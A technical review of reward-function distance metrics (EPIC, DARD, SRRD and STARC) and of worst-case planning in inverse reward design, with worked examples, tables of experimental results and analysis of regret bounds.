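The experiments used two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, the agent steers towards a random goal while avoiding other moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. The researchers measured each reward function's distance from the true one, trained a policy on it and scored the policy by the true reward. They repeated the whole process five times.

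Two of the reward functions were hand-written. One was a shaped version of the true reward. The other, called Feasibility, equalled the shaped reward on possible transitions and returned random noise on impossible ones. Two more were networks fitted to the shaped reward by regression, one on ordinary data and one on shuffled data that matched the transitions EPIC uses. The last was a network trained on comparisons between trajectories. The table gives distances under random coverage.

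| Reward function | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled data | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression, ordinary data | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
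| Comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

An agent in these environments would never encounter the noise in Feasibility, yet the EPIC distance between Feasibility and the true reward is large. The large distance is defensible if the dynamics might change, but misleading if they won't. The two regression rewards show the same problem in learned reward functions. In Bouncing Balls, training on the transitions EPIC uses cuts the EPIC distance from 0.690 to 0.014, although policies trained on the two rewards score about the same.

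The experiments give less evidence about whether DARD predicts how well a policy will do. In Bouncing Balls, all the returns lie between 9.6 and 12.2, and the policies trained on the true reward did worst, probably because shaping makes learning easier. The researchers also deliberately gave the networks input features that go wrong on impossible transitions. Reacher offers one clear test, since policies trained on the reward function learned from comparisons scored less than half as much as the others. DARD places that reward function further from the truth than the one learned by ordinary regression, at 0.064 against 0.050. The gap is larger than the standard errors explain, but small for such a large difference in returns. EPIC reverses the order, though its standard errors are large enough for the reversal to be chance. Under expert coverage, DARD's gap widens to 0.251 against 0.184.

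Replacing the simulator with a learned transition model barely changed most of these distances. The exception was Reacher under expert coverage, where the distance for ordinary regression fell from 0.184 to 0.143. When the arm's tip was near the target, the learned model tended to predict a next position too far from the target, so it missed some of the cases that are hardest to score, where a tiny movement determines whether the arm earns the reward for reaching the target.

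DARD also does badly when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward. In the PointMaze environment from the EPIC experiments, the DARD distance between a reward learned by regression and the true reward was 0.195 under random coverage, compared with 0.015 for EPIC. When the researchers made each time step five times as long, so that neighbouring rewards differed more, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. For the same reason, they had lengthened Reacher's time steps and added a reward for reaching the target.

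### The transformed reward can reverse the ranking

If m(s) is the average reward for leaving s under random actions, DARD's first three terms are R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s). This adds only potential shaping to R, so it keeps the ranking of policies. The last term depends jointly on s and s' and in general isn't a difference of potentials, so it can change the ranking.

The effect is easiest to see when the reward depends only on the state the agent enters. Call this reward q(s'). Two of the averages are then equal and cancel, leaving

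q(s') − E[q(S')].

This is the reward for the step minus the average reward for a random step from the same state. If every action available in a state earns the same reward, the result is zero, even when an earlier choice brought the agent there.

Suppose the agent starts in s0, where it has two actions. Action a leads to x and earns 1. Action b leads to y and earns nothing, but every action in y then leads to z and earns 10. From x or z, the agent moves to an empty state and stays there without further reward. With γ = 0.9, the return is 1 for a and 9 for b.

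| Step | Original reward | After DARD's transformation |
|---|---|---|
| s0 to x, by action a | 1 | 0.5 |
| s0 to y, by action b | 0 | −0.5 |
| y to z, by any action | 10 | 0 |
| Return of a | 1 | 0.5 |
| Return of b | 9 | −0.5 |

The transformation reverses the ranking without using any strange values on impossible transitions, since changing the 10 to 0 wouldn't alter the transformed reward of any step that can happen. On coverage data of such steps, the DARD distance is therefore zero between a reward function that makes b best and one that makes a best. An agent that optimized the second would lose 8 under the first, so no regret bound that shrinks to zero with the DARD distance can hold on that coverage. Skalse and colleagues note that DARD was introduced without a regret bound, and they conclude from their own analysis that it lacks the guarantees they prove for their metrics. They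 also point out that its transformation removes shaping but not S'-redistribution.

For worst-case planning, a changed ranking of actions is more serious than a wrong offset. Suppose one candidate reward function gives 10 for entering z and another gives 20. Action b returns 9 under the first and 18 under the second, while a returns 1 under both, so b is better under both candidates. After DARD's transformation, both candidates give 0.5 for a and −0.5 for b, so maximin picks a. DARD removes the offset that shaping adds, but it can reverse a ranking that every candidate agrees on.

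The DARD and EPIC transformations do coincide if random actions lead to the same distribution of next states from every state and both methods use that distribution, because the last term is then constant. Few environments of interest behave this way.

### Shaping that survives in a sparse sample

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* addresses a different case, in which we can't query the reward function at will and have only a sample of transitions with their rewards. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time in four directions can make fewer than 400 transitions. Canonical forms then have to be computed with some rewards missing, and they fail to remove some of the shaping, which the paper calls residual shaping.

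EPIC can leave residual shaping even when no rewards are missing. Its cancellation assumes that the states S and next states S' have the same distribution. If they don't, shaping changes every canonical reward by

γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')].

This is the same constant for every transition, so it doesn't affect the Pearson distance. It does affect worst-case planning, because it accumulates at every step. If the two averages differ by 1 and γ is 0.99, the reward at each step rises by 0.99, which adds 99 to every return in an endless task. Candidates with different potentials would gain different amounts, bringing back the offset that the canonical form was supposed to remove.

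Missing rewards cause errors that vary between transitions, and these errors do affect the distance. The estimates tested in the paper add up the sampled rewards but divide by the number of transitions in full coverage, which in effect counts every missing reward as zero. In a simulation with eight states, the researchers gave every transition a reward of 1, shaped the rewards with random potentials of up to 20 and calculated one canonical value 1,000 times. That value should always be zero. Its standard deviation was zero with full coverage, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing.

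The paper's own method, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), uses a longer formula:

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S1) − R(s, A, S2) − γR(S3, A, S4) + γ²R(S1, A, S5) − γR(S2, A, S6) + γR(S3, A, S6) − γ²R(S4, A, S5)].

S1 holds the next states after s', and S2 holds the next states after s, leaving out terminal ones. S3 holds all the states where sampled transitions begin. S4 holds the next states after those in S3, S5 holds the next states after those in S1, and S6 holds the next states after those in S2.

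The formula begins with DARD's averages for s and s' and an EPIC-style average over the whole sample. Alone, these would leave potentials for the states in S1 to S4. Each of the next four terms starts from one of these sets and cancels its potential, but introduces a new potential for the states where it ends. Two terms end in S5 and two in S6, and the terms in each pair have opposite signs, so the new potentials cancel.

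Only the last two terms pair states that may have no transition between them. Even so, the sample usually contains some of the transitions each of these terms needs, because S2 is part of S3 and S1 is part of S4.

### How much SRRD improves on EPIC and DARD

The paper proves that residual shaping causes a relative error of at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. The theorem assumes that transitions that follow the dynamics are almost never missing.

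This is weaker support than it seems. In the worst case, the proof bounds the residual shaping by 2M for all three methods. It then divides by Z times the number of terms remaining in each formula: two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. SRRD's bound is lower because its formula is longer. If γ is not rounded up to 1, DARD's residual is γ times EPIC's and SRRD's is γ² times EPIC's, which makes little difference when γ is near 1. The paper warns that the actual order may differ from the order of the bounds.

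The experiments are better evidence. On 20 × 20 versions of a grid world and Bouncing Balls, the researchers took separate samples from a reward function and a shaped version of it, so the correct distance was zero. As they increased the number of sampled trajectories from 1 to 2,000, SRRD approached zero at lower coverage than DARD, and DARD generally did better than EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, coverage stayed below 10 per cent and EPIC did almost no better than comparing the raw rewards. SRRD's advantage also held when they divided by the number of rewards actually present, so it doesn't come only from counting missing rewards as zero. The advantage disappeared when they added random noise up to five times the size of the largest reward.

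A second experiment tested whether the distances could be used to identify which agent a reward function came from. The classifier gave each reward function the most common agent label among its nearest neighbours. The tests covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward function in each. Averaged over the 28 combinations, accuracy was 67.3 per cent with raw rewards, 69.9 with EPIC, 70.0 with DARD and 73.6 with SRRD. SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 cases and better than DARD in 24. DARD had no consistent advantage over EPIC, which scored higher in 16 of the 28.

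SRRD also has a regret bound, with a factor of 32 instead of EPIC's 16. The proof treats the canonical reward as a shaped version of the original, which requires S3 and S4 to have the same distribution. The paper's ten-state example doesn't meet this condition, because the starting state is in S3 but not S4, and two terminal states are in S4 but not S3. Another step treats all the sets of next states as equal, as they would be under full coverage, where SRRD and EPIC coincide. The bound therefore guarantees little for the sparse samples that SRRD was designed for.

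If S3 and S4 differ, SRRD can add a reward that depends on the state the agent leaves, which can change the ranking of policies. This doesn't happen when rewards depend only on the state entered. In the example with actions a and b, applying SRRD to the full reward function leaves b ahead by 8, as before.

### Environment independence or reliable rewards

EPIC is independent of the environment, but this makes it rely on a learned reward function's values where they are least reliable. DARD and SRRD mostly avoid those values, but their distances hold only for the dynamics behind the model or the sample, so anyone who changes the environment has to measure them again. DARD and SRRD also take more computation, because they recalculate averages over pairs of states for each transition, while EPIC calculates only one such average, once.

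A planner who knows the environment loses little by giving up EPIC's independence from the environment's dynamics. The obvious fix for DARD is to drop its last term and keep R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s), which preserves the ranking of policies and uses only possible transitions. This leaves some shaping, with potential γE[Φ(S')], the original potential averaged one step ahead and multiplied by γ. Repeating the step shrinks the remaining shaping by another factor of γ. The SRRD paper finds the same shrinkage in longer versions of its formula, but stops early because each extra round takes more computation. If the rounds continue forever, the shaping vanishes, and the potentials they add sum to the expected discounted reward of an agent that acts at random from each state.

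## STARC: a distance that matches worst-case regret

The random agent's expected reward also appears in STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that Skalse, Gleave and colleagues proposed as an improvement on EPIC and DARD. To compute one, you put both reward functions into a canonical form, divide each canonical form by its size, and measure the distance between the results.

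The canonical form must be linear, so that adding two reward functions adds their canonical forms. It may differ from the original reward function only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, and two reward functions must share a canonical form exactly when they differ only by those two changes. The EPIC and DARD formulas don't meet these conditions because neither removes differences due to S'-redistribution.

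### Value-adjusted levelling

The most practical canonical form in the STARC paper is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. Pick any policy π and use it for all the reward functions. Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward, under R, of an agent that starts in s and follows π. Then

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where S' is a random next state after action a in state s.

Averaging over next states removes S'-redistribution, because the result depends only on the expected reward of each state and action. The V terms remove shaping. By the telescoping sum, shaping R with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so subtracting the new V(s) cancels the −Φ(s) in the shaped reward, and adding γV(S') cancels the γΦ(S'). The formula also preserves the ranking of policies, because it only averages over next states and adds shaping with potential V.

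Each canonical value measures how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Its average over the actions that π takes is zero in every state, so π itself has a return of zero, which matters for maximin.

In the example where DARD reversed a ranking, action a returns 1, and action b returns 9 because it leads to the reward of 10 in y. If π chooses at random, V is 5 in the starting state and 10 in y. VAL then gives 1 − 5 = −4 for a, 0 − 5 + 9 = 4 for b, and 10 − 10 = 0 for the step from y, so b is still ahead of a by 8.

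The STARC paper adds that V could come from a different environment where it is easier to calculate. This works for shaping but not for S'-redistribution. In the earlier example, rewards of 4 and 4 were changed to 8 and 0. Suppose that the state has no other action and no rewards follow. If V comes from an environment with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, the canonical values are 0 and −3.2, although the two reward functions are equivalent in the environment of interest.

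### The smallest version of a reward function

Another way to pick a representative is to take the smallest of the equivalent versions, with size usually measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared rewards). A reward function gives one number for each transition, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per transition. With 32 states and 4 actions, the space has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 dimensions. Shaping and S'-redistribution move the point within a flat subset of this space. The smallest version is the point in that subset closest to the origin, where a perpendicular from the origin meets the subset.

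This projection removes most of the dimensions, leaving one for each state-action pair minus one for each state, which makes 32 × 3 = 96. Skalse and colleagues prove that the smallest version exists and is unique for any L2 norm, including those that weight some transitions more than others. For other norms, it may not exist or may not be unique. The smallest version gives tighter regret bounds than other canonical forms, but it takes so much computation that they left it out of their experiments.

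*Calculus on MDPs* had already found the smallest version of a reward function when only shaping is allowed, using the idea of divergence from physics. It gives every allowed transition a positive weight. The divergence of a reward function at a state is the weighted total of the rewards for leaving that state, minus γ times the weighted total of the rewards for entering it. The full definition also divides by the state's own weight, which doesn't affect whether the result is zero. Exactly one shaped version of a reward function has zero divergence at every state, and it also has the smallest weighted L2 norm.

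A potential that is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere shows why. Shaping with it subtracts 1 from the reward for every exit from that state and adds γ to the reward for every entry. A reward function is at right angles to this change exactly when its divergence at that state is zero. If its divergence is zero in every state, it is at right angles to all shaping, so any shaping makes it longer.

The two-state example for EPIC has a single action, γ = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for moving from x to y. With equal weights, the divergence-free version gives −0.4 for staying in x, 0.3 for moving from x to y, 0.2 for moving back and −0.1 for staying in y. The rewards for transitions that start in x add up to −0.1, and those for transitions that end in x add up to −0.2. Multiplying the second sum by γ also gives −0.1, so the divergence at x is zero. The squared rewards add up to 0.30, compared with 0.3125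 for EPIC's canonical form and 1 for the original.

The divergence-free form uses only allowed transitions, like an ideal version of DARD, and it never changes the ranking of policies. The user still has to choose the weights, just as EPIC's user has to choose sampling distributions. The form also leaves S'-redistribution in place, so it doesn't meet STARC's conditions. This can matter a lot, as in the two-state case, where there is only one action, so all policies tie and every STARC canonical form is zero everywhere. The reward for moving to y and the reward for moving back therefore have a STARC distance of 0, although EPIC put them 0.45 apart.

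### Norms and distances

The next step divides the canonical form by its norm. A norm is a measure of size that is zero only for the zero reward function, doubles when the rewards double, and obeys the triangle inequality. Besides L2, common choices are L1, the sum of the absolute rewards, and L∞, the largest absolute reward. If the canonical form is zero everywhere, it stays unchanged.

Skalse and colleagues also suggest the range of returns,

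max J − min J,

which is the gap between the best and worst policies. This isn't a norm on all reward functions, because a reward made only of shaping has a range of zero without being zero. It is a norm on canonical forms, though. If the range is zero, all policies tie, so the reward function is equivalent to the zero reward and has the same canonical form. After division by the range, the best policy always scores exactly 1 more than the worst. In the example with actions a and b, the range is 8, so the canonical returns of −4 and 4 become −0.5 and 0.5.

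The final distance can be a norm of the difference between the two standardized rewards, or another metric, such as the angle between them, that always stays between two fixed positive multiples of a norm. Whatever the choices, two reward functions are at distance zero if and only if they rank all policies in the same order.

### Soundness and completeness

A useful distance should be small if and only if replacing one reward function with another does little harm. The STARC paper turns this into two conditions, both about someone who replaces policy π1 with policy π2 because π2 scores at least as high under R2, so J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1). The loss under R1 is J1(π1) − J1(π2).

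A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all reward functions and all such pairs of policies,

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2).

It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all reward functions, at least one such pair of policies has

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≥ L · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2).

Completeness also requires the distance to be zero when all policies are equally good under each reward function. Soundness ensures that a small distance means a small worst-case loss, and completeness ensures that a large distance means a large one. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric has both properties.

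Soundness is easiest to see when the range of returns is both the norm and the final distance. The distance d is then the range of the difference between the two standardized returns. Suppose switching from π1 to π2 lowers the standardized return under R1 but doesn't lower the return under R2. The difference between the two standardized returns then changes by at least as much as the R1 return falls, and it can't change by more than its range, d. The switch therefore lowers the original return under R1 by at most d times the range of returns under R1, so U is 1. Other norms and distances change only this constant, because any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant multiples of each other.

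The argument for completeness is geometric. Returns are linear in the visitation frequencies, so each reward function defines a direction in which returns rise fastest. If two reward functions are a distance d apart, the angle between their directions is at least some constant times d. The set of achievable frequencies is a solid body, so a small ball fits inside it. Some diameter of that ball is perpendicular to the direction of R2, and its two ends have equal returns under R2 but different returns under R1. The policies at the two ends are the pair the definition requires, because switching from the better one under R1 to the worse one doesn't lower the return under R2. The loss under R1 grows in proportion to the angle.

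Unlike EPIC, STARC can have such a lower bound because it uses the environment's transition function, but this means its distances hold only for that environment.

### How unique is the answer?

For any sound and complete distance d, the worst loss, as a fraction of the range, lies between L · d and U · d. Because any two such distances bound the same worst loss, they differ by at most a constant factor. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude that STARC metrics are essentially unique and that nobody should expect to improve on them substantially.

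The constants can be enormous, however. Suppose an agent starts in state s almost every time and in state r once in a million times. In each state, one of two actions gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the episode then ends. R1 and R2 agree about which action is right in s but disagree about r. The L2 version of STARC with VAL and a random policy puts R1 and R2 about 1.41 apart, the same as two uncorrelated reward functions. But switching to a policy that R2 ranks at least as high can lower the expected return under R1 by at most two millionths of its range. If the range is used as both norm and distance, the STARC distance is also two millionths.

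Both distances are valid STARC metrics, but they differ by a factor of about 700,000. The theorem guarantees that the ratio between them is bounded in each environment, but not that the bound is small enough to be useful, or that the same learned reward function will be closest to the true one under both metrics. The range gives much more meaningful numbers here, but computing it requires finding the best and worst policies for each reward function and for their difference, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

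### Why EPIC has a regret bound but is not sound

EPIC's original bound covers only optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues extend it to every pair of policies and every transition function:

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · ‖R1‖ · D_EPIC(R1, R2).

This looks like soundness, but it uses the size of the rewards, ‖R1‖, instead of the range of returns. Rewards can be large while the range of returns is small, because many large rewards may average out no matter what the agent does.

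In a small example, actions a and b each lead from s0 to u or v with equal probability, and no rewards follow.

| Transition | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| a, to u | 101 | 99 |
| a, to v | −99 | −101 |
| b, to u | −101 | −99 |
| b, to v | 99 | 101 |
| Expected reward of a | 1 | −1 |
| Expected reward of b | −1 | 1 |

The two reward functions rank the actions in opposite order. With uniform sampling over states and actions, EPIC's formula leaves both unchanged, because the average reward for leaving each state is already zero. Their correlation is 0.9998, so the EPIC distance is 0.01. Replacing the 100s with 1,000s would reduce it to 0.001. The distance is small because the large rewards match almost perfectly, even though the agent can't influence whether it receives a positive or a negative one. An agent that maximizes R2 chooses b and loses 2 under R1, the largest possible loss. EPIC's bound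 still holds, because a loss of 2 is small compared with the root-mean-square reward of about 47. A STARC metric averages rewards over next states before comparing them, so it treats the two reward functions as exact opposites.

The general proof likewise takes two opposite reward functions, shrinks both, and adds the same large S'-redistribution to each. Any distance that removes only shaping and scale fails on this pair, including one built on the divergence-free form.

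Whether this counts against EPIC depends on how a loss should be measured. Skalse and colleagues argue for comparing an agent's loss with how much it could have gained or lost. That is the natural choice when the unit of reward is arbitrary. When the unit is meaningful, a relative measure can exaggerate, because losing the whole range matters little if the range is one penny. The absolute loss is then the relevant number, and the size of rewards that the agent can't control is still a poor standard.

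EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose R1 gives 1 if one particular action in state s leads back to s and 0.1 if it leads to another state t. R2 swaps these two numbers, and both functions give zero for everything else. In every environment, the best policies under either reward function take that action in s as often as possible, or else all policies are equally good. The two reward functions therefore always agree, but neither is a shaped or rescaled version of the other, so their EPIC distance is positive. DARD has a similar problem because of its last term. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states in a fixed cycle, where the actions change nothing and all possible transitions earn zero. The DARD distance is still positive if the two reward functions differ on impossible transitions.

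### The test in random environments

The experiments compared 223 pseudometrics. One was the regret measured from rollouts, and the other 222 were combinations of a canonical form, a norm and a distance. The environments had 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each action could lead to about five states on average. In each of 192 environments, the researchers generated 16 pairs of random reward functions, some of them sparse, rescaled or shaped. They then moved from one member of each pair to the other in 16 equal steps and compared the starting reward function with the one at each step, for a total of 49,152 comparisons. Without these steps, nearly all the comparisons would have been between unrelated reward functions.

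For each comparison, the researchers found an optimal policy for each reward function and calculated how much that policy lost under the other function, as a fraction of the range. They averaged the two losses and correlated this average with each distance. The last column of the table gives the highest correlation for each canonical form across all norms and distances.

| Canonical form | L2 for both norm and distance | L1 for both norm and distance | Best combination |
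|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| Smallest shaped version | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

EPIC and DARD use L2 in their published form. With that norm, EPIC scores 0.778, DARD 0.782 and VAL 0.856. VAL scores 0.873 with L1. Only VAL produces a true STARC metric. VAL beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and distance, and 8 of the 10 best pseudometrics used VAL.

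Much of the gap between EPIC and VAL comes from the choice of norm rather than the canonical form. Some of the norms weight each transition by its probability, so they ignore impossible transitions. Using a weighted L2 norm and distance raises EPIC's correlation from 0.778 to 0.823, more than half of the way to VAL's 0.856. Weighting L1 or L2 doesn't improve VAL's correlation, because VAL already gives the same value to every next state of an action. The pseudometric with the highest correlation was VAL without the averaging, which leaves S'-redistribution in place and is neither sound nor complete. Its lead of 0.003 means little, especially because many of the 49,152 comparisons share an environment and a starting reward function.

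VAL's clearer advantage is that a poor choice of norm lowers its correlation less. Its correlation was at least 0.707 with every combination of norm and distance, while EPIC's fell to 0.052 for one combination and that of VAL without averaging fell slightly below zero for several. All the canonical forms still have to be normalized, because without dividing by a norm, none had a correlation above 0.19.

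The random environments also favour VAL. Most of the reward functions assign an unrelated random number to each possible next state, so averaging over next states removes a lot of noise. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible next state, so S'-redistribution affects only impossible transitions.

The experiment doesn't test the theorems directly either, because they concern the worst pair of policies that a switch could involve, whereas the experiment measured the loss from optimal policies only. STARC metrics are all equivalent in theory, but the spread from 0.707 to 0.873 among VAL's combinations shows that the choice between them matters in practice.

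### Estimating the distance in a continuous environment

The distance can't be calculated exactly in large environments, so Skalse and colleagues suggest training a neural network to predict V for a fixed policy, then estimating the averages from random samples. They tried this in Reacher, the simulated robot arm, using VAL with a random policy and L2 throughout. The true reward function penalizes strong actions and distance from the target.

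| Reward function compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped version | 0.90 | 0 |
| Extra, less important target | 1.26 | small |
| Random | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their values are wrong. A reward function equivalent to the true one has an estimated distance of 0.90, almost half of the maximum of 2. Unrelated errors in the two canonical forms probably weaken the correlation between them, which pulls every distance towards 1.41. An estimated distance of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 where the true value is 1, and 1.71 corresponds to about −0.46 where the true value is −1. This explanation is more likely than the STARC paper's suggestion that noise always adds to the estimate because the calculation sums absolute values, which would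 explain the first row but not the last, where the estimate is too low.

This may be acceptable to someone who only wants to rank several learned reward functions. But the estimate can't confirm that two reward functions are equivalent, and a regret bound calculated from it would be badly inflated. EPIC is much better at confirming equivalence because its averages don't require a learned value function. In PointMass, it put equivalent pairs less than 0.001 apart.

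### Cost and scope

The need to evaluate a policy is also the main objection in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. The paper calls VAL's correlation with regret only "marginally tighter" than that of EPIC and DARD, and sets STARC aside in favour of methods that don't require repeated policy evaluation. The objection is reasonable when the only data are a fixed sample of transitions, but weaker when a simulator is available. Evaluating one fixed policy is easier than searching for the best one, and the policy doesn't have to perform well. Still, V depends on the reward function, so each new candidate reward needs its own evaluation.

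The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. VAL can be computed in continuous environments such as Reacher, but without a proof that the regret bounds hold there. The dynamics don't have to be fully known, since samples of next states are enough. Skalse and colleagues don't regard the dependence on dynamics as a serious limitation, because a user who plans to deploy a reward function in a new environment can sample from that environment instead. This assumes that the user has access to it beforehand. Skalse and colleagues also describe distances that don't depend on the dynamics, but these have weaker guarantees.

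The definition of regret is also strict, because it covers every switch between policies that doesn't lower the expected reward under R2. The earlier reward functions, 10, 7, 0 and 10, 2, 5, share a best option. But switching from the middle option to the last raises the reward under the second function while losing 7 out of a possible 10 under the first, so a sound distance can't treat the two as close. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a weaker notion of regret might allow more permissive distances. That could be an improvement for someone who will simply maximize the learned reward, but a worst-case planner needs the stricter version.

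## Inverse reward design: a worst-case planner that needed a reference point

The arbitrary zero caused a practical problem for a robot planner designed to cope with badly written reward functions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target. She expects the robot to meet only grass and dirt, but after deployment it comes across lava. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value because she never considered it, so a robot that maximizes that function may drive into it.

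"Inverse Reward Design" treats the written reward function, the proxy, as evidence about what Alice wants, but only in the environment she had in mind. That environment had no lava, so a reward function that penalizes lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it, and the robot should consider both equally likely.

### From a proxy to a set of candidates

A trajectory ξ has a vector of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on each type of terrain. A reward function is a vector of weights w, and the trajectory's total reward is w·φ(ξ). Let φ̃ be the average features that a robot planning with the proxy would collect in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors call these the training feature counts.

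They assume that Alice picks a proxy with probability proportional to exp(β w\*·φ̃), where w\* holds the weights she really wants and β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate w:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the proxy, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over all the proxies Alice could have written, each with its own φ̃. Because of the division by Z(w), a candidate w doesn't become more probable just because it gives every trajectory a high reward. It becomes more probable only if the chosen proxy leads to behaviour with a higher reward under w than other proxies would have.

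Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. One approximation uses a random sample of proxies. Another sums over trajectories instead of proxies, which amounts to estimating the reward function as if the robot had watched β demonstrations with average features φ̃.

Neither version can determine where the zero point of the features should be. Adding the same vector φ0 to the features of every training trajectory multiplies both exp(β w·φ̃) and Z(w) by exp(β w·φ0), which cancels, so the probabilities don't change.

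### Lavaland

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps are 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, the robot has a feature for each terrain type and does not encounter lava in training. In another version, two sensors give matching readings for every cell during training, but lava produces the target's reading on one and grass's reading on the other. A robot that optimises the proxy reward literally may rely on the first sensor and head for the lava.

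Two harder versions replace each cell's terrain label with 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. Alice wants rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She either uses regression to predict these rewards from the raw numbers or trains a classifier to label each cell as one of the three types she knows.

The robot samples weights from the probability distribution and looks for a trajectory that does well under the worst of them. It avoided lava much better than a robot that maximized the proxy. The classifier version was the hardest for both robots, partly because the classifier can mistake lava for a target before the robot evaluates it.

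The experiment measured only the share of runs that touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of caution would also make their robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

### How a change of zero sends the robot into lava

Maximizing expected reward over the sampled weights is the same as planning with their average, which ignores the uncertainty, so the researchers chose worst-case planning. But as they explain in the paper's appendix, adding a constant vector to all the features can change which trajectory is best in the worst case, though it doesn't change which has the highest expected reward.

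In the paper's example, two actions have features φ1 and φ2. If φ2 is subtracted from both, action 2 earns zero under every candidate, and action 1 earns w·(φ1 − φ2), which is negative under any candidate that prefers action 2. The planner therefore picks action 2 unless every candidate prefers action 1. Subtracting φ1 instead would favour action 1 in the same way.

For example, suppose action 1 crosses a dirt cell and action 2 crosses a lava cell. Both candidates give dirt a reward of 1, but one gives lava −3 and the other gives it 7. The lowest reward is 1 for dirt and −3 for lava, so the robot crosses the dirt. If we subtract lava's features from those of both actions, lava earns 0 under both candidates, while dirt earns 4 under one and −6 under the other. The robot now crosses the lava, even though the difference in reward between the two actions is unchanged under each candidate. If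 the candidates are equally likely, expected reward favours lava by 1 both before and after the subtraction.

The subtraction has added 3 to every reward under the first candidate and −7 to every reward under the second. Potential shaping also gives each candidate its own offset.

In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) revises the appendix and adds that each sampled w represents a family of weights that agree on every comparison but not on absolute levels. He suggests that this would not matter with perfect inference, because the symmetries would cancel out.

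That is true in the special case where every candidate contains a constant bonus that is independent of its other weights. A minimum over all combinations of weights and bonuses then lowers every trajectory's score by the same amount, whereas a small sample pairs each set of weights with one random bonus. In the lava example, however, the offset depends on the weight for lava, so the robot's choice would change with the encoding even if the robot knew the probabilities exactly.

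### When the planner leaves its reference policy

The remedy in both versions of the appendix is to subtract a separate number c_i from each candidate's rewards. The thesis writes the new objective as

max over ξ of min over i of [w_i·φ(ξ) − c_i].

If c_i is the return of some fixed policy π0 under candidate i, then π0 is a reference policy and scores zero under every candidate. The two-action example then generalizes to any finite set of candidates. Write

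D_i(π) = J_i(π) − J_i(π0).

The lowest D_i(π0) is zero. Another policy π has a better worst case only if its lowest D_i(π) is above zero, so π must have a higher return than π0 under every candidate. If π has a lower return than π0 under even one candidate, the planner prefers π0, however small that loss is and however large the gains are under all the others.

Shaping a candidate doesn't change D_i, and rescaling it can't change the sign of D_i. So the candidates' original zeros and units don't affect whether the planner leaves the reference policy. The units still matter when the planner chooses among several policies that beat the reference.

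*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) uses this criterion for a company that wants to replace its current policy but is unsure about the transition probabilities. The current policy scores zero, so the chosen policy does at least as well under every set of probabilities the company considers possible.

They also show that the improvement may require randomization. In their example, one action gains 1 over the current policy under the first model and 0 under the second, while another gains 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Neither action improves on the current policy under both models, but choosing between them by coin toss gains 0.5 on average under each. Mixing can help even if each action is harmful under one of the models. If one action gains 3 and −1 and the other gains −1 and 3, the coin toss gains 1 on average under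 each model. The planner in inverse reward design picks a single trajectory, so it would miss improvements that require randomization.

With randomization allowed, the minimax theorem implies that the planner can do no better than the reference policy if and only if that policy is optimal for some weighted average of the candidate reward functions. Adding candidates never makes the reference easier to beat. If the candidates include a reward function and its negative, their equal average is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal for it and none can beat the reference.

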